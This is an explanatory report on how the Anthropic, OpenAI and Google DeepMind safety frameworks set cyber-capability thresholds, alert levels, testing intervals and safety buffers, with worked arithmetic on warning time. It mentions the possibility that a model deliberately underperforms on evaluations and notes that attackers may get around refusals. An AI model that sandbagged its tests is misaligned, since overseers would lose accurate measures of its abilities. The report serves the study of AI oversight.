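# Early-warning and alert thresholds for cyber capability in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks

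## Why do AI developers set a warning level below their cyber capability thresholds?

A safety framework is a published policy on how an AI developer will test its models for severe risks and respond to the results. Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could enable severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The safeguards include tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), filters that block dangerous requests, and limits on who may use the model.

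Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, take different positions on cyber-attack:

- Google DeepMind has one threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1", under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), if it helps people with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.
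- OpenAI has two. At High, a model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At Critical, it can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction.
- Anthropic has none. The threshold table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, with no row for cyber.

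Developers can't directly test whether a model has reached a level worded like these, so they rely on scores from a sample of hacking tasks and on expert judgment. Google DeepMind and OpenAI therefore also use earlier warning signals, which are results or events that they treat as reasons to assess a model more fully or to take precautions. The margin between the warning and the threshold is the safety buffer.

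The idea is slightly older than the frameworks. In "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023), Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers should test for dangerous abilities, including hacking, early enough for the results to inform decisions about training and release. Anthropic published the first safety framework that September, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and OpenAI followed in December. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, counted twelve companies with one by the end of 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

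Google DeepMind made early warnings central to its framework. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised "early warning evaluations" that would alert the company as a model approached a critical capability level (CCL), and said the company would run them often enough to have notice. They also pointed to the company's research on measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. This is harder than pass-or-fail scoring, which gives zero both to a model that fails at the last step of an attack and to one that never starts. Anthropic instead wrote a margin into its release rule. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, the company could release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

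### What the margin is for

Developers need a buffer below the threshold because they test at intervals and models improve between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, a set of hacking challenges in which the model proves success by retrieving a hidden string. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Neither score would have triggered a hypothetical alarm set at 80%, although the trend gave good reason to expect the next model to pass it. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model might reach High. Google similarly defines an alert threshold as one that flags when a model may reach a CCL before the company's next full assessment. The buffer therefore has to be wider when tests are further apart or models improve faster.

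Tests can also understate what a model can do. Testers have a few weeks to find the prompts, tools and computing time that bring out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, while attackers can take as long as they like. If a model breaks into a test machine on one attempt in five, a tester who allows one attempt records a success rate of 20%. An attacker who allows ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting in at least once, and can usually see which attempt worked.

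Tests can underestimate what a model can do. In an October 2024 entry in its policy history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers). It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, since an attacker may find a way around refusals, and includes among its research topics the possibility that a model will deliberately underperform. Setting the warning level below the threshold gives some protection against all these sources of error, though nobody can say in advance how large the gap should be.

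Then there is the time it takes to build safeguards. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an upcoming model, Astra. As it explained in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it tightened security at once and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Eleven days later a significant number of jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The finding that Astra did meet the Critical threshold came on September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Had OpenAI waited for that finding before it acted, it would have spent the intervening weeks training and testing the model under weaker controls. (Part of the work responded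 to a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so the delay is not a clean measure of what one warning costs.)

A company also has a commercial reason to want early warning. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A developer that had no warning would have to stop development and design them from scratch. The same framework commits OpenAI to begin safeguard work once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before any formal finding.

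### When to test, and what to do with a result

These frameworks use two kinds of trigger, which are easy to confuse because both can lead to more testing. A testing trigger requires a developer to run an assessment after a set number of months, when the computing power used in training has grown by a set multiple, or when a new model is ready for release. A result trigger determines what the developer has to do after the assessment is scored.

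OpenAI's testing triggers cover every frontier model it plans to release. They also cover some internal agents, updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability, and changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Anthropic's early policy set tests every three months, and later every six. Computing power is the easiest trigger to measure, but more of it does not always mean more risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, suggests in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) using compute only as a first signal and then comparing the new model with a reference model.

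The distinction between triggers that set when a model is tested and triggers that respond to test results is not always clear. For later versions of a model it has already assessed, Google first looks at general traits such as size and scores on ordinary benchmarks, and a large enough change can lead to a new full assessment. In that case, a result rather than a schedule determines when the full assessment happens. The two kinds of trigger can still fail independently. A developer that tests weekly may get no useful warning if the alarm score is too high, and even a well-chosen score can't flag a model that nobody tested.

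### False alarms and missed alarms

A developer setting a warning level has to balance the risk of missing a dangerous model against the risk of a false alarm. In a hypothetical example, ten models take the same hacking test and score 15, 25, 35, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 80 and 90 out of 100. The four that score 55, 65, 80 and 90 have reached the capability threshold. The test is imperfect, and the model that scores 60 has not reached the threshold even though it outscores one that has.

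| Alarm score | Models that set it off | False alarms | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (50) | 6 | 2 (scores 50 and 60) | 0 |
| High (75) | 2 | 0 | 2 (scores 55 and 65) |

OpenAI wants its tests to have both high recall and high precision. Recall is the share of dangerous models that set off the alarm, which here is four out of four with the low alarm and two out of four with the high one. Precision is the share of alarms set off by dangerous models, which is four out of six with the low alarm and two out of two with the high one. No alarm score gives both perfect recall and perfect precision on this test. A low alarm also doesn't make up for poor elicitation. If testers had given the 65-point model the wrong tools and it had scored 45, it would have set off neither alarm.

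How low a developer should set the warning level depends on what happens when a model reaches it. If specialists simply take a closer look, a false alarm means some extra work and perhaps a delayed launch, while a missed warning may put a dangerous model on the market without protection, so a low level makes sense. If reaching the level instead switched on the full set of safeguards, every false alarm would restrict customers, and in cyber many of those customers are defenders. Finding a flaw in order to fix it is largely the same work as finding it in order to exploit it. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the models Anthropic offers to everyone block most cyber work for this reason, and security professionals have to apply for one of three tiers of wider access. The best argument for having two levels instead of one very cautious threshold is that the developer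 can tolerate false alarms at the lower level, where little happens automatically, without restricting defenders.

But an alert that every model triggers soon stops being informative. Google may therefore update an alert threshold if a model has reached it but is still distant from the CCL and the risks remain acceptable. That seems reasonable if the judgment about distance is sound, but Google makes that judgment and also wants to release the model. OpenAI has at times accepted the risk of a false alarm at the capability threshold itself. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and EU rules, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

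### From quiz questions to real software

The scores come from tests that vary widely in cost and realism. The cheapest are knowledge tests, in which the model answers multiple-choice or open questions about computer security. Software can grade the answers, so a developer can run these tests on every version of a model. They measure what the model knows, which is not the same as what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum also warns of contamination, where the answers have leaked into the training data, and saturation, where models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

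In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model gets hacking tools and an isolated environment, and has to carry out a task such as breaking a cipher or finding the weak point in a web application. Success is easy to check. But every challenge has a flag to find, whereas a real intruder can't be sure that a weakness exists, and published solutions to old challenges may have been in the model's training data. Developers also equip their models differently, so scores are hard to compare across companies.

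Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which the model must find a way in, gain higher privileges and move from machine to machine until it reaches its objective. This is closer to a real intrusion, but a range may have no defenders, so a model can succeed there with conspicuous activity that a security team would have caught.

Tests on real software are the most realistic of the four kinds. Some, such as CVE-Bench, which OpenAI has cited, and CyberGym, which Anthropic has cited, use publicly known vulnerabilities in real programs. The hardest require the model to find zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, and experts may then have to confirm that the findings are real and serious. These zero-day tests are also the closest to the wording of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's CCL concerns the help a model gives people, which none of the four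 kinds of test measures directly. A developer needs a controlled trial to measure that, with one group of people attempting cyber tasks with the model and another without it.

Largely because of cost, developers use some tests for early warning and others to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and reserves "deep dives", such as expert attack exercises and outside evaluations, for cases that need more evidence. For some of the automated tests, a poor result helps rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but OpenAI does not treat a good result as proof that it has.

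The table shows what each company attaches to its results. OpenAI calls its trigger an "indicative threshold"; "indicator threshold" means the same thing.

| Company | Name of the trigger | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alert threshold | Test results, expert assessments or other information suggesting that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment | Closer assessment of the distance to the CCL, then a response plan, usually with safeguards |
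| OpenAI | Indicator threshold | A preset score on an automated test | An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, then recommends safeguards, no further action or a deep dive |
| Anthropic | None for cyber in its scaling policy; the nearest is the "off-cycle update" | Public release of a model significantly more capable than all those whose biological, chemical, misalignment or research-automation risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | A published analysis of that model's relevant risks, with no explicit requirement to cover cyber |

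## How often are models retested, and how wide is the safety buffer?

A safety buffer has to cover at least the time between two tests, so a developer that tests every six months needs a warning at least six months before a model would reach the capability threshold. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put a number on the testing interval in their frameworks, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind also put one on the buffer. They have since removed nearly all of these numbers. The only fixed interval left is Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report sets out the dangers its models pose and how Anthropic limits them, but the policy doesn't require it to cover cyber.

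| Framework | When the company tests | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (September 2023) | At every 4x increase in effective compute, or every three months | 6x in effective compute |
| OpenAI Beta (December 2023) | As often as needed, including at every increase of more than 2x in effective compute | No number; forecasts instead |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 (2024) | At every 6x increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning | 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |
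| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | At every 4x increase in effective compute, or every six months | No number; a case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly" | An alert threshold with no number |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Before each release the framework covers | No number |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | Before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after a large enough change | An alert threshold with no number |
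| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | No testing interval; a Risk Report every three to six months | None for cyber |

### The unit behind the rules

Most of the early rules measured progress in effective compute. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, understates progress because developers also find methods that get more ability out of the same number of calculations. Effective compute includes those gains. Under Anthropic's definition, a new model has 4x the effective compute of an old one if it performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training compute.

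Google defined the term slightly differently, as a single measure that combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. It relied on scaling laws, which relate those quantities to a model's performance. Google roughly estimated that a 6x increase in this measure would correspond to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. That fits a common rule of thumb that training compute is proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. With six times the compute, a developer that scales model size and data equally makes each √6, or about 2.4, times larger.

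Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage of training, on a weighted mix of datasets in fields such as coding and science. But a model can get much better at hacking later, through fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets it use tools, and a pretraining score doesn't measure those gains. Both companies therefore also set a time limit between tests. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no metric for these later gains. The limit ensures that models are retested, but it stays the same however quickly their abilities improve.

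Anthropic guarded against slow drift by comparing each new model with the last one that had gone through full testing, which was not necessarily the previous release. Two successive models that each gained 2x would therefore trigger full testing, even though neither gain would have done so alone.

### How the fixed numbers disappeared

Anthropic's first policy called for full tests at every 4x increase in effective compute or every three months, with alarms set 6x below the threshold. Version 2.0 kept the 4x trigger, extended the interval to six months and dropped the 6x buffer. According to Anthropic's change log, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic had also admitted at the time that the latest round finished three days late, and the teams had used those days to improve elicitation. The company said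 it dropped the buffer because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large it should be.

Each change is defensible by itself, but the two work poorly together. A longer interval needs a wider buffer, and Anthropic lengthened the interval in the same revision that removed the buffer's number. It replaced the number with a requirement that staff make a positive case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make after release. If they couldn't, the company had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. For a model just under the threshold, the official in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready.

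The case had to include forecasts of how much elicitation techniques might improve and how well the model would score on the same tasks at the next round. These forecasts had replaced the 6x figure. As of May 2025, Anthropic called them informal and hoped to improve them until it could rely on them for judgments about risk.

Most of this didn't apply to cyber. Version 2.2 listed it as an ability that needed investigation but had no threshold yet, and allowed Anthropic to test for it before or after releasing a model. A test after release can still be useful, but it can't give any warning before the public has the model. Anthropic hoped to publish updates on cyber about every six months.

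Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the 4x and six-month triggers too. In the change log, Anthropic calls it a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't single out the testing interval. In the policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, which is at least consistent with giving up a fixed schedule for them. The remaining three-to-six-month rule governs publication. Since July 2026, a Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that cutoff could be missing from Risk Reports for about seven months. A significantly more capable model would need an off-cycle update sooner.

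Google DeepMind dropped its numerical testing intervals within a year. Version 1.0 of its framework said the company was "aiming" to test models at every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It described the framework as a pilot that Google meant to have working by early 2025. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, said instead that the company intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional jump in ability. The section on testing gives no reason for the change. It usefully adds that the company may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress outpaces the safety buffer, but it doesn't require either step or specify how much progress would be too much.

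By version 3.1, Google had replaced the schedule with a list of events that trigger testing. It runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as access for a few trusted testers. For later versions, it runs what it calls material capability change assessments after post-training. A new full assessment is required only if performance has clearly improved and Google believes the gain could seriously weaken its earlier argument that the model's risks are acceptable. This avoids a lot of pointless testing, but it makes the decision to retest depend on how large a safety margin Google thought it had at the last assessment. If Google overestimated that margin, the error carries over into the new decision.

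OpenAI began with the tightest compute trigger of the three. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) promised to test before, during and after training, often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no multiple for the safety buffer and relied on forecasting. A dedicated team would study how dangerous capabilities grew with scale and report every month to the company's leadership, its board and its Safety Advisory Group. The rules on security and release applied to models "forecasted to reach" a risk level as well as to those that had reached it.

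The Beta also defined a Medium level for cyber, below High and Critical, at which a model made skilled attackers markedly more productive, for instance by saving them more than half their time on key tasks. Reaching Medium was a visible sign that a model might reach High next.

Version 2 removed the 2x trigger, the monthly report and the Medium level. OpenAI said the lower levels had played no part in how it ran its safety work in practice. It does not mention the 2x trigger in any of the twelve items in its change log. It comes closest to explaining that removal in a passage on why the framework needed updating, where it says that advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less training than before. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that some improvements need no major new training run. If so, a trigger based on training compute will miss them.

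That is a good argument against relying on compute alone, and it applies to all three companies. Tying tests to releases avoids the problem, because a model gets tested however it improved, but the test then comes at the end of the process. The Beta promised routine tests during training, while version 2 requires them then only if forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

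### What a 6x buffer is worth in months

The original rules had the advantage that anyone could check whether they fitted together. In Anthropic's first version, setting aside the calendar-based testing rule, the alarm goes off at 6x below the threshold and the company tests at every 4x increase. In the worst case, a model is just short of the alarm when the company tests it. By the next test, its successor has gained 4x and sets off the alarm, with a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 left before the threshold.

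Converting this into time requires a growth rate, and a footnote in Anthropic's current policy gives two illustrative ones. If developers use 3x more compute each year and their algorithms become 3x more efficient, effective compute grows 9x a year. If progress then doubled in speed, two years' growth would fit into one, and effective compute would grow 81x a year (9 × 9). Anthropic uses these numbers to explain what it would count as AI dramatically speeding up AI research. They are neither measurements nor specific to cyber.

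At a steady growth rate of g a year, an increase by a factor of k takes 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g) months:

| Increase in effective compute | Time at 9x a year | Time at 81x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (worst-case margin with a 6x buffer and 4x tests) | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| 2x (OpenAI's testing interval in 2023) | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 4x (Anthropic's testing interval) | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
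| 6x (Anthropic's buffer; Google DeepMind's interval and buffer) | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

So a buffer that appears to give ten months of warning guarantees only about two. By the same calculation, Google DeepMind's original numbers guarantee none. With a test at every 6x and an alarm 6x below the CCL, the worst-case margin is 6 ÷ 6 = 1, so the model could reach the CCL just as it takes the test that should have given the warning. Google wanted alarms that would go off before that point, so the true margin might have been somewhat wider. Testing at every 2x, as OpenAI planned, would have left a factor of three under a 6x buffer, or six months at the slower rate. A developer can get more warning by testing more often or setting the alarm lower.

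At 9x a year, effective compute grows by only about 1.7x in three months, so the three-month retesting deadline arrives long before the 4x trigger. Anthropic's first policy therefore gives at least 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 months of warning, as does Google DeepMind's. If Anthropic had kept its 6x buffer when it moved to a six-month deadline, the guaranteed warning would have fallen to 3.8 months. At 81x a year, the three-month deadline guarantees 1.9 months. The six-month deadline has no effect at that rate because compute reaches the 4x trigger first, so the warning is back to 1.1 months.

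These figures make testing at fixed intervals look more effective than it is, because they assume that a slightly better model is always available to test. In practice, a developer may spend months on one large training run and end up with a model several times ahead of anything it had before. Testing the old model every three months reveals little about the new one. Regular testing only helps if testers also examine unfinished versions during training, as OpenAI's Beta framework promised.

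Testing also takes time. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of the trigger. In the worst case of the 4x-and-6x example, subtracting that month leaves 1.2 months to build safeguards at 9x a year and about three days at 81x. OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that testing can take most of a month, since the company needed 25 days to get from the warning to the Critical finding. That summer OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face incident.

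A small testing error could also use up the whole margin. If weak elicitation makes a model perform as if it had 1.5x less effective compute, an alert set 1.5x below the threshold won't trigger until the model reaches the threshold.

### Does cyber skill rise smoothly with compute?

This arithmetic assumes that ability rises smoothly and predictably with effective compute. Without that assumption, "6x below the threshold" doesn't correspond to any particular test score.

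To set such an alarm, a developer would have to test a series of models of increasing effective compute on the same hacking tasks and draw a curve through their scores. It would then extend the curve to the score it takes to represent the threshold, divide the effective compute at that point by six, and use the curve's score at the lower compute as the alarm. Every step is uncertain, and extending the curve is the most uncertain because it means predicting the scores of models that nobody has built.

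In its October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic said that its tests in one domain, which it did not name, had not been designed to establish the 6x buffer. It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its methods could not give confident predictions about buffers. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at that time, which was the same assumption that the buffer had rested on. It added that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

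There is a reason to doubt the assumption for cyber in particular. An intrusion is a chain of steps, and one failure can end it. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model has the same chance of success at each, independently of the others. The chance of completing the whole attack is that number raised to the tenth power:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole ten-step attack |
|---|---|
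| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily at the individual steps, while its success rate on the complete attack rises from negligible to over 50%. A developer that measures only complete attacks sees very little progress for a long time and then a sudden rise. The example is simplified, since real attackers can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But it suggests that an alarm should be based on individual steps as well as complete attacks, because progress on the steps is visible earlier.

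Anthropic's 4x trigger could also miss a jump in cyber capability because it used effective compute, which was an average over several kinds of task. A new training method that mainly helped models find software flaws might barely raise an average dominated by general coding and science, so it would not trigger a retest. A model could also gain 4x on the average while hardly improving at hacking. That would lead to a round of unnecessary tests, which is a much less serious error than missing a real gain in hacking ability.

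Effective compute is still an easy way to notice that a new model deserves a closer look, even during training. It is a much weaker measure of how far a model is from a dangerous level of hacking skill, and the 6x buffer relied on it for that purpose.

### How fast is cyber ability growing?

A more direct approach is to measure cyber ability itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete unaided, based on the time a human expert would need. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months.

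The same 6x compute buffer can correspond to very different gaps in skill, depending on how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. Suppose a capability threshold corresponded to tasks that take an expert ten hours. At a growth rate of 9x a year, the buffer covers 9.8 months. If task length doubles every eight months, it grows about 2.3-fold in that time, so the alarm would have to go off when models could manage tasks of about 4.3 hours. If it doubles every four months, it grows about 5.5-fold, and the alarm would have to go off at about 1.8 hours. These figures are rough because they combine an illustrative growth rate with a measured trend, and nobody has shown that ten hours or any other task length corresponds to a threshold.

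Cyber capability can also depart sharply from its trend, as it did in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a restricted group access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

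If a model reaches a level seven months early, the warning shrinks by seven months. That is more than three times the 2.2 months guaranteed by a 6x buffer with tests at every 4x, and it would use up just about all of the 6.8 months that the three-month clock provided. Only the full 9.8 months would exceed the loss, and that much warning is available only if a test happens to fall right after a model passes the alarm.

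The comparison is loose, since Epoch AI measured the ability to exploit flaws and the old buffers were defined in terms of effective compute. One surprising model also doesn't prove that the trend has changed. Still, a warning system exists largely to catch surprises, because if progress always followed the trend, a developer could predict when it would reach the next threshold and test much less. The jump in OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges, from 27% to 76% within three months, also suggests that capability can rise unexpectedly fast, though a percentage on one test doesn't translate into months of progress.

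It seems more useful to set the alarm by working back from the time a developer needs. If the developer tests every six months, takes one month to test and decide, and takes another to put safeguards in place, it needs eight months in total. If task length doubles every eight months, the alarm should then be at half the threshold, or five hours in the ten-hour example. Allowing for a jump like Mythos Preview's raises the total to 15 months and lowers the alarm to about 2.7 hours. If task length doubled every four months instead, the alarm would be at about 45 minutes. An alarm that low would go off for many models that are far from dangerous, so the developer would do better to test more often.

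### What serves as a buffer now

None of the three companies now gives a figure for its cyber buffer, and they have put different things in its place.

Google DeepMind still sets an alert threshold below the capability threshold itself. The gap between the two follows the same logic as the old 6x rule, because it has to cover the time until the next full assessment. The framework gives neither the size of the gap nor the date of that assessment. A narrow gap may be enough if Google tests every few weeks, but the figures above suggest that it has to be a good deal wider if the next full assessment is half a year away. Outsiders can't tell whether the gap is wide enough, and the framework leaves it to the company to notice when it has become too narrow.

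Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which mark significant but less than severe risks at a lower capability than a CCL. Google has so far defined them only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misaligned AI, so cyber does not yet have a tracked level below its CCL. Google says it may add other risks later.

OpenAI relies on precaution. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "appropriate safety margins" without giving a size, and OpenAI's example is its practice of treating doubtful cases as over the threshold. This protects well against a test that underestimates the current model, which a 6x buffer did only by accident. It does less to give OpenAI time to prepare, because by the time OpenAI can't rule out that a model is over the threshold, the model already exists and may really be over it. The safeguards then have to be ready almost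 at once. The High level gives some earlier notice for Critical, because a model at High must already have strong safeguards, but High has had no level below it in the Preparedness Framework since OpenAI removed Medium. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release and to better reflect the abilities of future models, so its margins may change again.

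Anthropic's current policy states no safety margin for cyber, and it would be hard to state one without a cyber threshold to measure from. For AI that automates research, Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for lighter safeguards. Version 2 of the policy had already set such a checkpoint in that field at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that reached it would prompt tests for the full threshold, and Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by then. Anthropic has not set a similar checkpoint for cyber, though one would require only a set of tasks clearly easier than the dangerous ones, without estimating effective compute or extrapolating a curve.

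## How does Google DeepMind's alert threshold work, and what happened when Gemini models reached it?

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies with a named alert threshold below its cyber capability threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold in spring 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro have reached it since. Each time, Google concluded that the model was still below the CCL. How reassuring these conclusions are depends on how Google decides that a model has reached the alert threshold but not the CCL.

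### From a test result to a response plan

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google first identifies scenarios in which a model could contribute to a severe cyber-attack. It then writes tests for those scenarios, called early warning evaluations, and runs them before a new frontier model's first general release. Testers try to give the model the software, tools and computing time that it would have in real use. For later versions of the model, Google may run a lighter set of automated tests to confirm that they are still below the CCL.

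Google then compares the evidence with its alert threshold. For every alert threshold, it can now use expert assessments and other information as well as test results. In version 3.0, Google explicitly allowed this only for the thresholds on AI research. The change helps when specialists notice an ability that the tests miss. But outsiders have a harder time checking whether a model has reached a threshold, since there may be no single score to compare the model with.

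When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's staff estimate how close it is to the CCL and analyse the risk, with outside experts if needed. They then write a response plan. Most plans centre on protecting the model's weights from theft and guarding against misuse, through measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, suspending accounts and verifying users.

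Google has to do much more if it finds that the model has reached the CCL. It must write a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before any external release. Google also recommends security strong enough to protect the weights from insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Below the CCL, Google treats a model's risk as acceptable for both further development and release. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google therefore must look more closely and make a plan, but only a finding that the model has reached the CCL can block its release.

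The alert threshold is also useful when a model doesn't reach it. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that Google can then assume that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. This assumption only works if ability rises without large, sudden jumps. Once a model has passed the threshold, Google can't make that assumption about its successors and has to test them directly.

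### How the rules have changed since 2024

| Version | What sets off the alarm | Pausing work after an alarm | If the model is still far from the CCL | Cyber CCLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | A "pass" on a set of early warning evaluations | If safeguards aren't ready, Google pauses or adds protocols such as more precise tests | No separate rule | Autonomy, enablement |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | An "alert threshold" on the evaluations | The response plan may include a pause | The plan may add further tests | Autonomy, uplift |
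| 3.0 (September 2025) | An alert threshold on the evaluations | No rule | The plan may add further tests | Uplift |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | An alert threshold that may also draw on expert judgment and other evidence | No rule | The plan may update the alert threshold | Uplift |

The rules on pausing have weakened the most. In version 1.0, Google wrote that if a model passed the early warning evaluations before adequate safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take extra steps to keep the model from reaching a critical capability level without safeguards. In version 2.0, a pause was only something the response plan might include, and version 3.0 left it out of the plan.

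This matters little if the alert comes early enough, because Google can build safeguards while work continues. The old rule would have been useful if the alert came late, for instance because a model jumped in one step from below the alert threshold to just short of the CCL. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra was a response of this kind.

Google has also changed how it describes the gap between its alert thresholds and the CCLs. In the May 2025 model card, it put the thresholds "significantly below" the CCLs. In a glossary added to the framework in April 2026, it sets them "marginally earlier". On a plain reading, the buffer Google describes has gone from wide to narrow, and its change log doesn't mention this. But the first phrase may refer to ability and the second to time, since a model can cross a wide gap in ability quickly when progress is fast.

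In 2024, Google was exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model met its evaluation thresholds. It now aims to inform governments only when a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

### From two cyber thresholds to one

The alert threshold is only meaningful relative to the CCL above it, and Google has rewritten its cyber CCLs twice.

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had two cyber capability levels. A model reached "cyber autonomy" if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations, and "cyber enablement" if it could help an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical infrastructure. In version 2.0, Google replaced enablement with "cyber uplift", which shifted the concern from amateurs to fairly well-resourced attackers. A model reached this level if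 it made high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper than with the AI tools of 2024.

In version 3.0, Google dropped the autonomy level and adopted its current definition of uplift, which compares expected severe harm with that in a world without generative AI. The new baseline makes the CCL easier to reach, because the help people already got from AI in 2024 now counts. The focus on severe harm may make the CCL harder to reach, because an attack can become ten times cheaper without causing severe harm, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

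The new definition is closer to what people worry about, but it's harder to test. A developer can estimate a cost saving by looking at which parts of an attack a model can do. To estimate expected harm, it also has to guess how many attackers will use the model and how well defenders will respond. Another drawback is that, without the autonomy level, unaided hacking no longer has its own threshold, even though it is the ability cyber tests measure most directly. Automated attacks on small, badly protected organizations now count only if Google considers them high-impact and they add up to severe harm.

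### Should Google be able to raise its own alarm?

Before the April 2026 revision, Google could already adjust the alert threshold when progress outpaced the safety buffer, which would normally mean lowering it. The revision added a clause that lets a response plan update the threshold for a model still distant from the CCL. Google doesn't use the word "raise", but an update would naturally raise the threshold when a model has reached it too early.

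Four Gemini models had reached Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold by February 2026, and staff may start to treat such alerts as routine. This is a good reason to raise the threshold, so that the next alert is informative again.

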